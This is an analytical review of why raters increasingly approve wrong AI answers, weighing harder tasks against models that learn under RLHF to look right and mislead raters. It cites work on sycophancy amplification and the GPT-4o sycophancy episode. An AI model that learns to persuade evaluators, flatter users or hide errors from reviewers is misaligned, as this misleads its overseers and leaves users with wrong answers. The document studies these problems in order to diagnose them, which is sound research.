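# Harder Tasks as a Rival Explanation for the Gap Between Approval and Correctness in Newer AI Models

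## Approval, correctness and the problem of harder tasks

Developers learn much of what they know about their AI models' quality from people who read a question and a model's answer. Raters approve an answer when they judge it correct or good. Verified correctness means that the answer is right according to a check that does not rely on the rater, such as an answer key or a full set of tests for a computer program. The approval–correctness gap is the share of answers that raters approve minus the share that are correct.

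If the gap between approval and correctness grows from one release of a model to the next, the newer model may have learned to convince people. People may also be asking it harder questions and checking the answers to those questions less well. Both explanations are consistent with the same measured gap, but they require different fixes.

### How people judge answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with human ratings, describes ratings given through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply, scores from 1 to 5, and choices between two answers shown side by side. Side-by-side choice is the usual method for collecting training data, but Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Raters only have to prefer it to the alternative, and both may be wrong, so these votes are a loose measure of correctness.

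Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked raters directly whether answers were correct. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long reading passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They gave their confidence that the answer was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The independent check took much more work. For the reading questions, three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct choice. A program had to pass every test in a set that averaged 34. In a pilot study, raters wrote 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers, so a program that breaks only on those inputs would pass the rater's tests and fail the full set.

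Now take a model that answers 100 questions. Raters approve 85 of the answers, and the answer key shows that 82 are correct. The gap is 3 percentage points, which sounds harmless, but it can hide very different situations:

| | Correct answers approved (of 82) | Wrong answers approved (of 18) | Gap | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 82 | 3 | 3 points | 17% |
| Careless raters | 75 | 10 | 3 points | 56% |

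The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approve. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that raters reject, which is zero for the careful raters and about 9% for the careless ones. The gap between approval and correctness is the wrong answers approved minus the correct answers rejected, as a share of all answers, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel.

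False approval rates are hard to compare between two models because the models may fail on different questions. Wen and colleagues therefore compare the rates only on questions that both models answered incorrectly.

### Why a reward for approval could teach a model to look right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers with an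 automatic check, so the reward follows correctness more closely.

Developers want RLHF to produce correct answers to factual questions, but the training raises the reward model's score, and the reward model learned from the judgments of people in a hurry. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive, flattering or long. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. If such features earn a higher score, training will make them more common in wrong answers as well as right ones, even if neither the developer nor the model intends it.

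Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it happens. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their first theorem covers any measurable trait of an answer. In the idealised version of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the share of answers with the trait changes by

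p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers with the trait before training, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that have it, m₀ is the same average among answers that lack it, and Z is the same average over all answers. Training makes the trait more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a model cannot solve a certain problem. Half the time it gives a bare wrong answer, and half the time it gives the same wrong answer with a confident, well-referenced argument. If the reward model scores the argued version one point higher and β is 1, training raises the argued version from 50% of answers to 73%. The model is no better at the problem, but people whose preferences match the reward model's scores will now approve of its answers more often.

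In the formula, the effect is also close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Optimisation only magnifies a bias that is already in the reward. For human ratings, Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to the raters' own preferences. If the reward came from unit tests or a proof checker, a bias towards wrong answers would instead indicate a badly specified check.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a real product. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw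 the update three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer about a release, but weaker evidence about correctness, because the company's account does not include a count of wrong answers that users approved.

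### The rival explanation

Wen and colleagues begin their paper by observing that people use language models for more complex tasks as the models become more capable, and that subtle errors in complex work are harder to catch. Someone who once asked a model for a ten-line function may ask its successor to rework a whole program, and may miss more errors despite being just as careful. This could happen even if neither model was rewarded for approval.

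Call each question or task an item, and the shares of easy and hard items the item mix. A growing gap can then have three causes:

- A harder item mix. Raters are as good as ever at each level of difficulty, but more of the items now come from the levels where they do badly. This is a composition effect: the average changes because the mix has changed, with nothing different at any one level.
- Subtler errors. The items stay the same, but a more able model makes fewer obvious blunders, and its remaining mistakes are harder to see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Saunders and colleagues, who found that larger models produce outputs that are harder to critique.
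- Learned persuasion. Training rewarded approval, and the model acquired a tendency to make its answers look right whether or not they are.

Capability-driven drift is a change in the gap between approval and correctness that would occur even if no one had ever rewarded the model for convincing raters. It includes changes caused by a harder mix of tasks and by subtler errors.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute combine all three causes in one argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which considers what could go wrong if AI agents took over much of the research on AI safety. They expect errors to become harder to catch as people give the agents tasks that are harder to verify. They also expect more capable agents to produce more complex work, such as more elaborate experiments, which is harder to evaluate. Finally, they argue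 that training on human feedback concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. They reason about these mechanisms but do not estimate how much each one contributes.

Subtler errors and learned persuasion are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart, because a single wrong answer may look the same under either. They differ in how the model came to write that answer, so experiments that compare a model before and after RLHF, such as that of Wen and colleagues, are especially important here.

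The distinction matters for what a developer does next. If the cause is a harder item mix or subtler errors, raters need help with checking, and changing the reward would do little because the questions would be as hard to check as before. Bowkis and colleagues list ways to help, such as selecting and training the judges, requiring agents to point to the important decisions in their work, having reviewers deliberate in a structured way, or splitting a task into parts that are easier to check. They doubt that the simpler measures will be enough for the hardest research tasks.

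If a model has learned to persuade raters, its training reward needs to change. Better checking would catch some of the bad answers, but as long as the reward is based on approval, training will keep favouring whatever still gets past the raters. The two remedies overlap, since a better check can also supply a better reward. Even so, a developer who misdiagnoses the problem may waste effort retraining a model when only its users' questions have changed, or may blame the questions when the model has learned persuasion and so leave the faulty reward in place.

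### Hard for whom?

The harder-tasks explanation depends on what "harder" means. An item can be hard for a model to solve, hard for a person to solve, or hard for a person to check. The difficulty of checking is what affects raters, and it can differ completely from the difficulty of solving.

Anagrams can be hard to solve but easy to check. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) scores questions from 0 to 100 by the estimated percentage of people who would fail them. The string "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 96.78, yet anyone given the solution "acknowledgements" can confirm it in a minute by crossing off the letters. The study also asked people to judge models' answers on five kinds of task. They accepted wrong answers rarely enough for Zhou and colleagues to call the range safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.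 Another task was to name the largest city less than 98 km from Altea. A wrong city looks as plausible as the right one, and a rater has to check every candidate to be sure.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives more examples. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to verify as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, since a competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check with the answer key. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on the checker's tools and time as well as on the item. A researcher with an answer key can easily identify a wrong answer that a rater with three minutes would struggle to fault.

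Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Lambert says a core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But in a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), participants were more confident about solving problems than about verifying solutions. All of them said they could solve the simple problems, while 86.4% felt able to verify a solution. For complex problems, the figures fell to 63.6% and 59.1%. These results are only weak evidence against the intuition, because only about two dozen people took part and they assessed themselves.

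Difficulty for models is also a poor guide to difficulty for people. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of test questions to estimate how hard each question was for models. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))). They compared b with human-based measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the length of the answer. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems, but in another set the correlation with answer length was negative, at −0.28.

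Some of those measures are crude stand-ins for what people find hard. Zhou and colleagues calibrated theirs to human expectations and found that models' correctness fell clearly as expected difficulty rose. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, also found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. A researcher who ranks questions by how often models fail therefore cannot assume that the same ranking shows how well people check the answers.

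Harder checking doesn't necessarily widen the gap either. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examined AI models as checkers and found that harder problems mainly made them reject more correct answers, with no clear trend in how well they caught wrong ones. This is partly because a checker may work out its own answer, get it wrong, and then reject a correct answer that disagrees with it. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. Wrongful rejections lower approval, so if people erred in the same way, harder questions would narrow the gap. But the people in the study by Zhou and colleagues did not reject more answers as difficulty rose, and they still frequently accepted wrong ones, even though they could recognise the hard questions.

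## Deployment data: are newer models given harder questions?

The harder-tasks explanation assumes that people bring harder questions to newer models. Arena, which runs a public website where people compare models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both publish enough usage data to test this. Both use AI models to label how demanding each request is, so changing the labelling model can make requests appear harder or easier when they haven't changed.

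### The share of hard prompts on Arena

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The user then picks the better answer, declares a tie, or marks both as bad. Users choose their own prompts, so the mix of prompts can change from month to month.

Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, scored each prompt from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these criteria:

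- Specificity: it asks for a specific output.
- Domain knowledge: it covers one or more specific fields.
- Complexity: it has several components, variables or levels of reasoning.
- Problem-solving: the model has to work actively on a problem.
- Creativity: the approach calls for some invention.
- Technical accuracy: the answer has to be technically accurate.
- Real-world application: it relates to a practical use.

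A prompt with six or more points counts as hard. "Hello" scores zero and "what is cake" scores one. Meta's Llama-3-70B labelled over a million prompts, and about 20% of them scored six or more.

The criteria describe how demanding a request is, not how hard the answer is to check. Two prompts in the hard category both score six, but one is much easier to check. It asks for the integral of e^(−x²) over the whole real line, with a step-by-step explanation, and anyone can look up the answer, √π. The other asks how to make a hydroponic nutrient solution for lettuce, with the precise amount of each nutrient. A reader would need to know some plant chemistry to spot a mistake in the answer.

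*Chatbot Arena Categories* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, October 2024) found that people pose harder questions as models improve. The shares of hard prompts, coding, mathematics and detailed instructions had all been increasing since Arena's launch in April 2023. The paper also found more hard prompts during the school year, when students may be asking about homework. A model that joins Arena in October may therefore receive a harder mix of prompts than one that joined in July, regardless of their abilities.

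LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that hard prompts made up 37.33% of votes on a redesigned site between late May and late July 2025, almost double the 20% of May 2024. In between, LMArena replaced Llama-3-70B with DeepSeek-V3 as the labelling model. LMArena attributes a drop in instruction-following prompts to this change but does not adjust for it when reporting the increase in hard prompts.

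LMArena's accuracy figures allow a rough adjustment. LMArena compared both labelling models with a reference that counted a prompt as hard if at least two of four stronger models labelled it hard. Recall is the share of the reference's hard prompts that a labelling model also labels hard, and precision is the share of that model's "hard" labels that agree with the reference. The share of prompts the model labels hard therefore equals the share that are hard in the reference, multiplied by recall and divided by precision.

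| Labelling model | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 77.2% | 48.7% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 59.9% | 0.76 |

Both models miss many hard prompts, but DeepSeek-V3 misses fewer, so it would label about a fifth more prompts as hard on the same set. Dividing 37.33% by 1.2 to correct for this gives about 31%, still well above 20%. The correction assumes that the labelling models do as well on the 2025 prompts as they did on LMArena's small test set.

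Other changes make the comparison even less exact. In May 2024 the site's operators began to thin out the most common prompts, mostly greetings, which removed about 8.6% of votes. If none of the removed prompts was hard, this would raise a 20% share of hard prompts to about 22%. The share also depended on the labelling model, even within a single month. LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?*, also from May 2024, used GPT-4-Turbo with the same seven criteria and classed about 27% of a sample of 3,500 battles as hard.

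Coding prompts offer a partial cross-check because Arena identifies them with fixed rules that look for features such as code blocks and the names of programming languages. LMArena reports a substantial increase in coding too, which the new labelling model cannot explain. But the rules check answers as well as prompts, so models that write more code would also raise the count. Mathematics, however, lost share in the 2025 data, although the two labelling models perform almost identically on it.

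The prompts on Arena probably did get harder, but by less than the published figures suggest. Suppose the share of hard prompts rose from 20% to 31%, and the gap between approval and correctness is 20 points wider on hard prompts than on the rest. The overall gap would then grow by 0.11 × 20, or about 2 points. If the gap grew by 10 points between two releases, this shift would explain only about 2 of those points. The rest would have to come from the models, or from prompts becoming harder within the hard category. That could easily happen, since a request to repair one function and a request to build a whole application can both score six.

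### Votes that both answers are bad

A "both bad" vote is more informative than a vote for one side, because the winning answer may still be wrong. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) calculated how often users cast this vote in battles between the top 25 models. Including only these models keeps pairs of weak models from dominating the result.

Users rejected both answers in roughly 17–20% of these battles before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period. So dissatisfaction fell by about half while the prompts were probably getting harder.

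The rate also fell within demanding categories. For software prompts that Arena classes as expert, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. In mathematics, it started at around 25–27% and fell substantially. It fell less in medicine, finance and law.

Gostev warns that not every movement in these curves reflects a change in the models. People's prompts and expectations have changed since Arena opened, and harder requests can raise dissatisfaction even as models become more capable. He suggests this may explain the fluctuations in categories such as programming for graphics chips. People who ask for a computer game today may also want a more complex one than people did two years ago.

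Even a steady fall in the "both bad" rate could mean either that models make fewer errors or that users notice fewer of them. Suppose both answers are wrong in 20% of battles and users notice nine times out of ten, which gives a rate of 18%. The rate would drop to 9% if both answers were wrong half as often, but also if they were wrong as often as before and users noticed only 45% of the time. The second case would be a steep rise in false approval, but Arena's votes would be the same in both. "Both bad" votes also include complaints unrelated to correctness, such as when both answers are unfunny jokes.

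Gostev's talk also includes results from BullshitBench, which gives every model the same set of about 155 nonsensical questions, so changes in what users ask can't affect the comparison. One question asks how much of the variation in how often a team deploys software is due to its indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. A good answer rejects the question. The latest Claude models did so most reliably, while the GPT and Gemini models went along with the nonsense about half the time, and successive releases from OpenAI and Google did not reliably improve. The benchmark tests a narrow skill and another AI model graded the answers, but it is one case where user dissatisfaction fell without steady improvement on a fixed test.

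Harder prompts may also come with different voters. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares models' scores on general prompts with their scores on the hardest prompts from expert users, after correcting for answer style. On general prompts in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465, practically a tie. On expert prompts, Claude scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440, a 105-point lead that corresponds to winning about 65% of votes on the Elo scale. LMArena attributes the wider spread to experts' higher standards.

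If the people who ask the hardest questions are also the best at checking the answers, false approval will rise less than expected under the harder-tasks explanation, in which the same raters face harder items and miss more errors. To measure the effect, a developer would need to record who is judging as well as what they asked.

### Why old and new scores are hard to compare

Arena's headline ranking adds another problem for anyone who wants to follow approval from release to release. Its scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

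πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

One number per model is enough only if the conditions of the contest stay the same. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, we can reasonably expect Tom to beat Ronald at chess, but we can't infer who would win at tennis.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the mix of prompts on Arena has been changing. Besides the growth in complex prompts, they found that languages other than English rose from 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Meanwhile, most older models have dropped out of the comparisons. Of 243 public models, they count 205 that Arena had effectively retired by almost never showing them to users, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

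They tested the combination in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model B, for example, had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task and a 20% chance on the second. Most prompts in the first 1,000 battles came from the first task, and the mix shifted towards the second task in the next 1,000. They ran the simulation once with all four models throughout and once with D retired at the halfway point.

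The two runs produced different rankings. With D retired, models B and C ended up too high, and A and D too low. The battles between B and D partly explain this. If the two tasks were equally common, B would beat D only 55% of the time. When D leaves early, nearly all of their battles come from the task that suits B, so few losses on the other task offset B's wins.

Singh and colleagues chose the win rates in their simulation, so it shows that rankings can change in this way, but not how far off Arena's real ranking is. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they disclose this. Even so, the score of a model that Arena retired in 2024 reflects prompts from 2024 and earlier, so the gap between its score and a 2026 model's comes from differences in the questions as well as the models.

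Models that are active at the same time are easier to compare. When Arena's users write their first prompt, they don't know which models will answer, so they can't save hard questions for the newest one. Two models active in the same month should therefore get a similar mix of opening prompts, and most of the drift in difficulty is between months. Reweighting the votes to a fixed mix of prompts can correct for part of that drift if both models answered enough prompts of each kind.

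### What people bring to Claude

In most AI products, unlike in Arena, the user knows which model is answering and can often choose it. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on the use of Claude in this setting.

For the January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, in November 2025, and a million exchanges from its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. One measure of a task's difficulty was the years of schooling needed to understand the prompt. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks that required less than a high-school education and 66% for college-level tasks. Task length made more difference. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

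Claude itself produced all of these numbers by reading each transcript and judging how much schooling the prompt required, how long a person would need, and whether the task had succeeded. Anthropic compared Claude's judgments on chats with those of a human researcher, using a small set of conversations on which users had given feedback. For the API, Anthropic used internal and synthetic data. It describes the measures as directionally accurate but warns against treating any of them as exact.

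This kind of success rate is closer to approval than to verified correctness. If a user thanks Claude for a wrong answer and leaves, the transcript may look like a success. If Claude also misses subtle errors in advanced work, as human raters do, the true decline from simple to college-level tasks is larger than four points.

People's choice of tasks may hide more of the decline. Anthropic points out that people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to handle, which raises the success rate above what a random sample of tasks would give. They may also give a better model harder versions of similar tasks, in which case a real improvement would not show up in the success rate. The task categories are too broad to reveal this, because "debugging" covers both fixing a small error in one function and restructuring an entire codebase. In a summary of the same edition, Anthropic (2026) says it expects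 people to give Claude harder tasks as the model improves.

The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), has better evidence that harder work goes to stronger models. It covers the models people chose in February 2026, when Opus was Anthropic's most capable class. Among paying users of Claude.ai, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, compared with 45% of educational tasks. For every additional $10 in the hourly wage of the occupation that normally does the work, the share of conversations that used Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API. A comparison of approval rates between Opus and a cheaper model would therefore compare different tasks, even within a single week.

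Experience had a similar effect. For each additional year since a user signed up, the prompts required almost one more year of schooling. Users who had joined at least six months earlier were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, again in Claude's judgment. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, the difference was about 3 points. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or the people who got poor results may have left.

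All this might suggest that the average task on Claude.ai became harder over time. Between the two samples it became slightly easier:

| Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly wage for the task | $49.30 | $47.90 |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |
| Share of personal conversations | 35% | 42% |
| Share of coursework | 19% | 12% |

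Anthropic released Opus 4.5 soon after the first sample and Opus 4.6 around the time of the second, so the average value of tasks on Claude.ai fell while the models improved. New, more casual users asked about sports results and the weather, and some students were on holiday. Programming work was also moving from Claude.ai to the API, partly through the coding tool Claude Code, and the average value of tasks on the API rose.

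The item mix can therefore shift in opposite directions in two products from the same company, which a developer can use to test whether harder questions explain a rise in approved wrong answers. If raters had approved more wrong answers on Claude.ai over those months, a harder mix would be an unlikely cause, because the mix had become a little easier. The same finding on the API would be much more ambiguous, because the mix there had become harder.

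The June 2026 edition continues the pattern. Anthropic (2026) reports that its most recent users apply Claude to lower-paid work than the highly technical early adopters did. Opus handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. People also delegate more in Claude Code. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session for the same purpose had one human prompt. The strongest models therefore do much of their work where people intervene least along the way, although people may still check the finished product carefully.

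### The missing answer key

Arena records votes, and Anthropic records Claude's impression of whether a task succeeded. Their figures support the premise that the mix of questions changes and sometimes becomes harder. But neither checks the answers against a key, so the figures don't show how large the gap between approval and correctness is, or whether it is growing or shrinking.

Arena's data could fill part of this gap. In July 2025 LMArena released 140,000 conversations with the users' votes, including votes that both answers were bad. About 7% of the recent prompts were mathematics and about a quarter involved code. A researcher could check many of those answers with a solver or a set of tests, then count how often users picked a winner when both answers were wrong, separately for hard prompts and the rest. Although the votes are a loose measure, the comparison would give a first estimate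 of how much more often users miss errors on hard prompts.

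## Experiments on what makes a wrong answer hard to catch

Researchers with an answer key can count the wrong answers that a checker approves and see whether the count depends on the question or on the model that answered it. Several groups have done this since 2024, some with human checkers and others with AI checkers.

### People checking easy and hard items

Zhou and colleagues published their experiment in *Nature* in 2024. The newest model in it is GPT-4, in versions from 2023, so its findings about models are now history, while its findings about how people check have dated less. They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from the open research project BigScience. There were five kinds of task:

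- Addition: sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits.
- Anagrams: scrambled words of 3 to 20 letters.
- Geography: the largest city within a given distance of another.
- Science: multiple-choice questions, from basic facts to graduate level.
- Transformations: reworking a given text, such as shortening the keynote talks in a conference schedule and moving everything else forward.

Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty differently for each of five tasks. They counted the carried digits in a sum and the letters in an anagram, and treated questions about obscure cities as harder than questions about famous ones. For transformations they combined the length of the text with the amount of editing, and for science they used existing human ratings. They then used a survey of people's expectations to put all five measures on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, while adding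 a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one scores about 99.

In a second survey, participants saw a question with a model's output and marked the output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Avoidant outputs include refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues compared these verdicts with the true answers and plotted how often people marked a wrong answer as correct at each level of difficulty.

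Outside easy additions and many anagrams, these curves had no safe range, even for the questions that people considered easy.

On the hardest questions, models were wrong more often, but participants did not reject more of their answers. For example, raters who catch 70% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, whatever the difficulty, would reject 16% of all answers if 10% were wrong and 46% if 60% were wrong. Participants who checked this well at every difficulty would have rejected far more of the hard answers. So these participants either became more lenient as the questions got harder or could barely tell right from wrong at any difficulty. In both cases, approval stays level while correctness falls, so the gap between them widens.

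Zhou and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on the models. The participants may also have lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, since most were not experts. For example, someone without a chemistry degree has little chance of judging an answer to the science question about which reagents turn an adamantane acid into an amine. Zhou and colleagues chose participants from the general public so that difficulty would mean the same thing across all five tasks, but their curves may not apply to a developer that employs specialists.

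A more recent experiment suggests that people also give little weight to a task's difficulty when deciding how far to trust a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment measured people's willingness to use the tool after seeing it fail, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the errors themselves.

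How well raters catch wrong answers also depends on the material they have. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI answers against a source document. Some had only the document, some also had relevant passages picked out by a search tool, and some had an explanation written by an AI model. Both aids made checking faster, but people with the AI explanations relied more on the answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages worked well for simple checks, but for complex ones people may be more accurate if they read the whole document.

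Even good raters may gain little from a model's explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With 152 judgments in each condition, the difference is about four judgments, so the reasoning may not have hurt accuracy, but it clearly didn't help much.

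Raters can also become more lenient over the course of a project. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* gradually came to accept speculative content as "good enough". If a developer's raters do the same between two releases, approval will rise even if the models and the questions stay the same.

### When refusals become wrong answers

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested also differed in which questions they answered. Early GPT-3 models often produced a refusal or an irrelevant continuation, which a reader can easily recognise as a failure. These outputs were much rarer in text-davinci-003, released in 2022, than in the smallest GPT-3 model, and wrong answers took their place. Non-answers rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

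This can widen the gap between approval and correctness even on a fixed test. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and raters approve every correct answer, no avoidant ones and 40% of the wrong ones:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 60 |
| Avoided | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong | 15 | 35 |
| Wrong but approved | 6 | 14 |
| Gap | 6 points | 14 points |

The newer model is far more useful, and the raters are no easier to fool. The gap between approval and correctness more than doubles because the newer model attempts questions the older one did not attempt and gets many of them wrong.

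If the older model mostly avoided the hardest questions, the questions that the newer model attempts will also be harder on average, and raters may miss a larger share of the errors. This effect was probably small in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Avoidance rose with difficulty in only a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science, and even there the correlation was weak. The main change was in the number of wrong answers. A developer who compares releases on a fixed test should count avoidant answers separately, because the set of answers that raters have to check still changes between releases.

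Model size and instruction tuning both contributed to the increase in wrong answers. LLaMA and BLOOM models come in pairs with the same initial training, but only one model in each pair is tuned to follow instructions. The tuned models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Among the untuned models, larger ones also gave more wrong answers, even though they were correct more often.

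Training a model to follow instructions can evidently replace refusals with wrong answers even when no one rewards approval. The drop in avoidance also appears in BLOOMz, a version of BLOOM tuned on examples of many tasks without human ratings, so it need not be an early form of learned persuasion. Ratings could still contribute to the drop in other models. Zhou and colleagues note that tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain, and raters who dislike hedging would produce such a penalty. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, so the trend may not have continued.

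### AI models checking each other

*Variation in Verification* (September 2025) replaced the human checkers with AI models, which allowed a much larger experiment. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each served as both answerer and checker. They worked on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions of general academic knowledge and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. All the problems had known answers, which the checkers did not see.

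Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty score as

d(x) = the average, over all 15 models, of the share of attempts at problem x that were correct

A high score therefore means an easy problem. They picked eight of each model's 64 attempts for checking, four correct and four wrong where possible. Without this balance, most of the answers checked would have been correct on easy problems and wrong on hard ones, and a checker that approved everything would have looked excellent on the easy problems. The checkers wrote out their reasoning and then gave a verdict.

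The researchers split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Their main result was that difficulty affected how often checkers accepted correct answers but did not clearly affect how often they caught wrong ones. This held when the researchers reworded the checkers' instructions and when they estimated difficulty from how much a model's repeated answers disagreed.

Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, this leads them to reject correct answers that differ from their own mistaken ones. Comparing answers may also explain why they didn't approve more wrong answers. An open-ended mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so a checker with the wrong answer will still disagree with most other wrong answers.

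The protection is weaker when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the checker always picks one of the two wrong ones. It will reject every correct answer and approve the half of the wrong ones that match its own choice. Its average accuracy on right and wrong answers is 25%, worse than flipping a coin. The researchers use this to explain why checkers scored below chance on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options. With ten options, two wrong answers picked at random would match only one time in nine.

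### Why people and models gave different results

The two studies seem to disagree on whether harder questions raise the false approval rate:

| | Zhou and colleagues | *Variation in Verification* |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Mostly non-expert people | 15 AI models |
| Meaning of "hard" | People expect to fail | Models often fail |
| Right and wrong answers | Proportions vary with difficulty | Balanced where possible |
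| Correct answers on hard items | No rise in rejections overall | Checkers reject more of them |
| Wrong answers on hard items | People often accept them | No clear trend in how many checkers catch |

Part of the disagreement may arise because people and models find different tasks hard. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which gave both the same test, people tended to do worst on the types of question where models did best, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. People struggled most with logical deduction, which models almost always solved, but they found it easy to count objects in pictures, which was among the models' least accurate types. Within a single type of task, such as the Dutch puzzles of *The Shared Word*, what is hard for people can match what is hard for models more closely. But *Variation in Verification* mixes many types of problem, so its hardest quarter may include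 some that people would check without trouble.

A more direct explanation is that the human and model checkers worked differently. A model can always produce some answer of its own to compare with the one it is checking, while a person who can't begin to solve the problem has to go by how convincing the answer looks.

*Variation in Verification* also tested two reasoning models as checkers, versions of Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba that think at length before giving a verdict. Both caught fewer wrong answers as problems got harder, as the harder-tasks explanation predicts, so the divide can't simply be between people and machines. These are only two models from one family, but many current models reason at length, so this result may be a better guide to today's AI checkers than the flat trend in the other 15.

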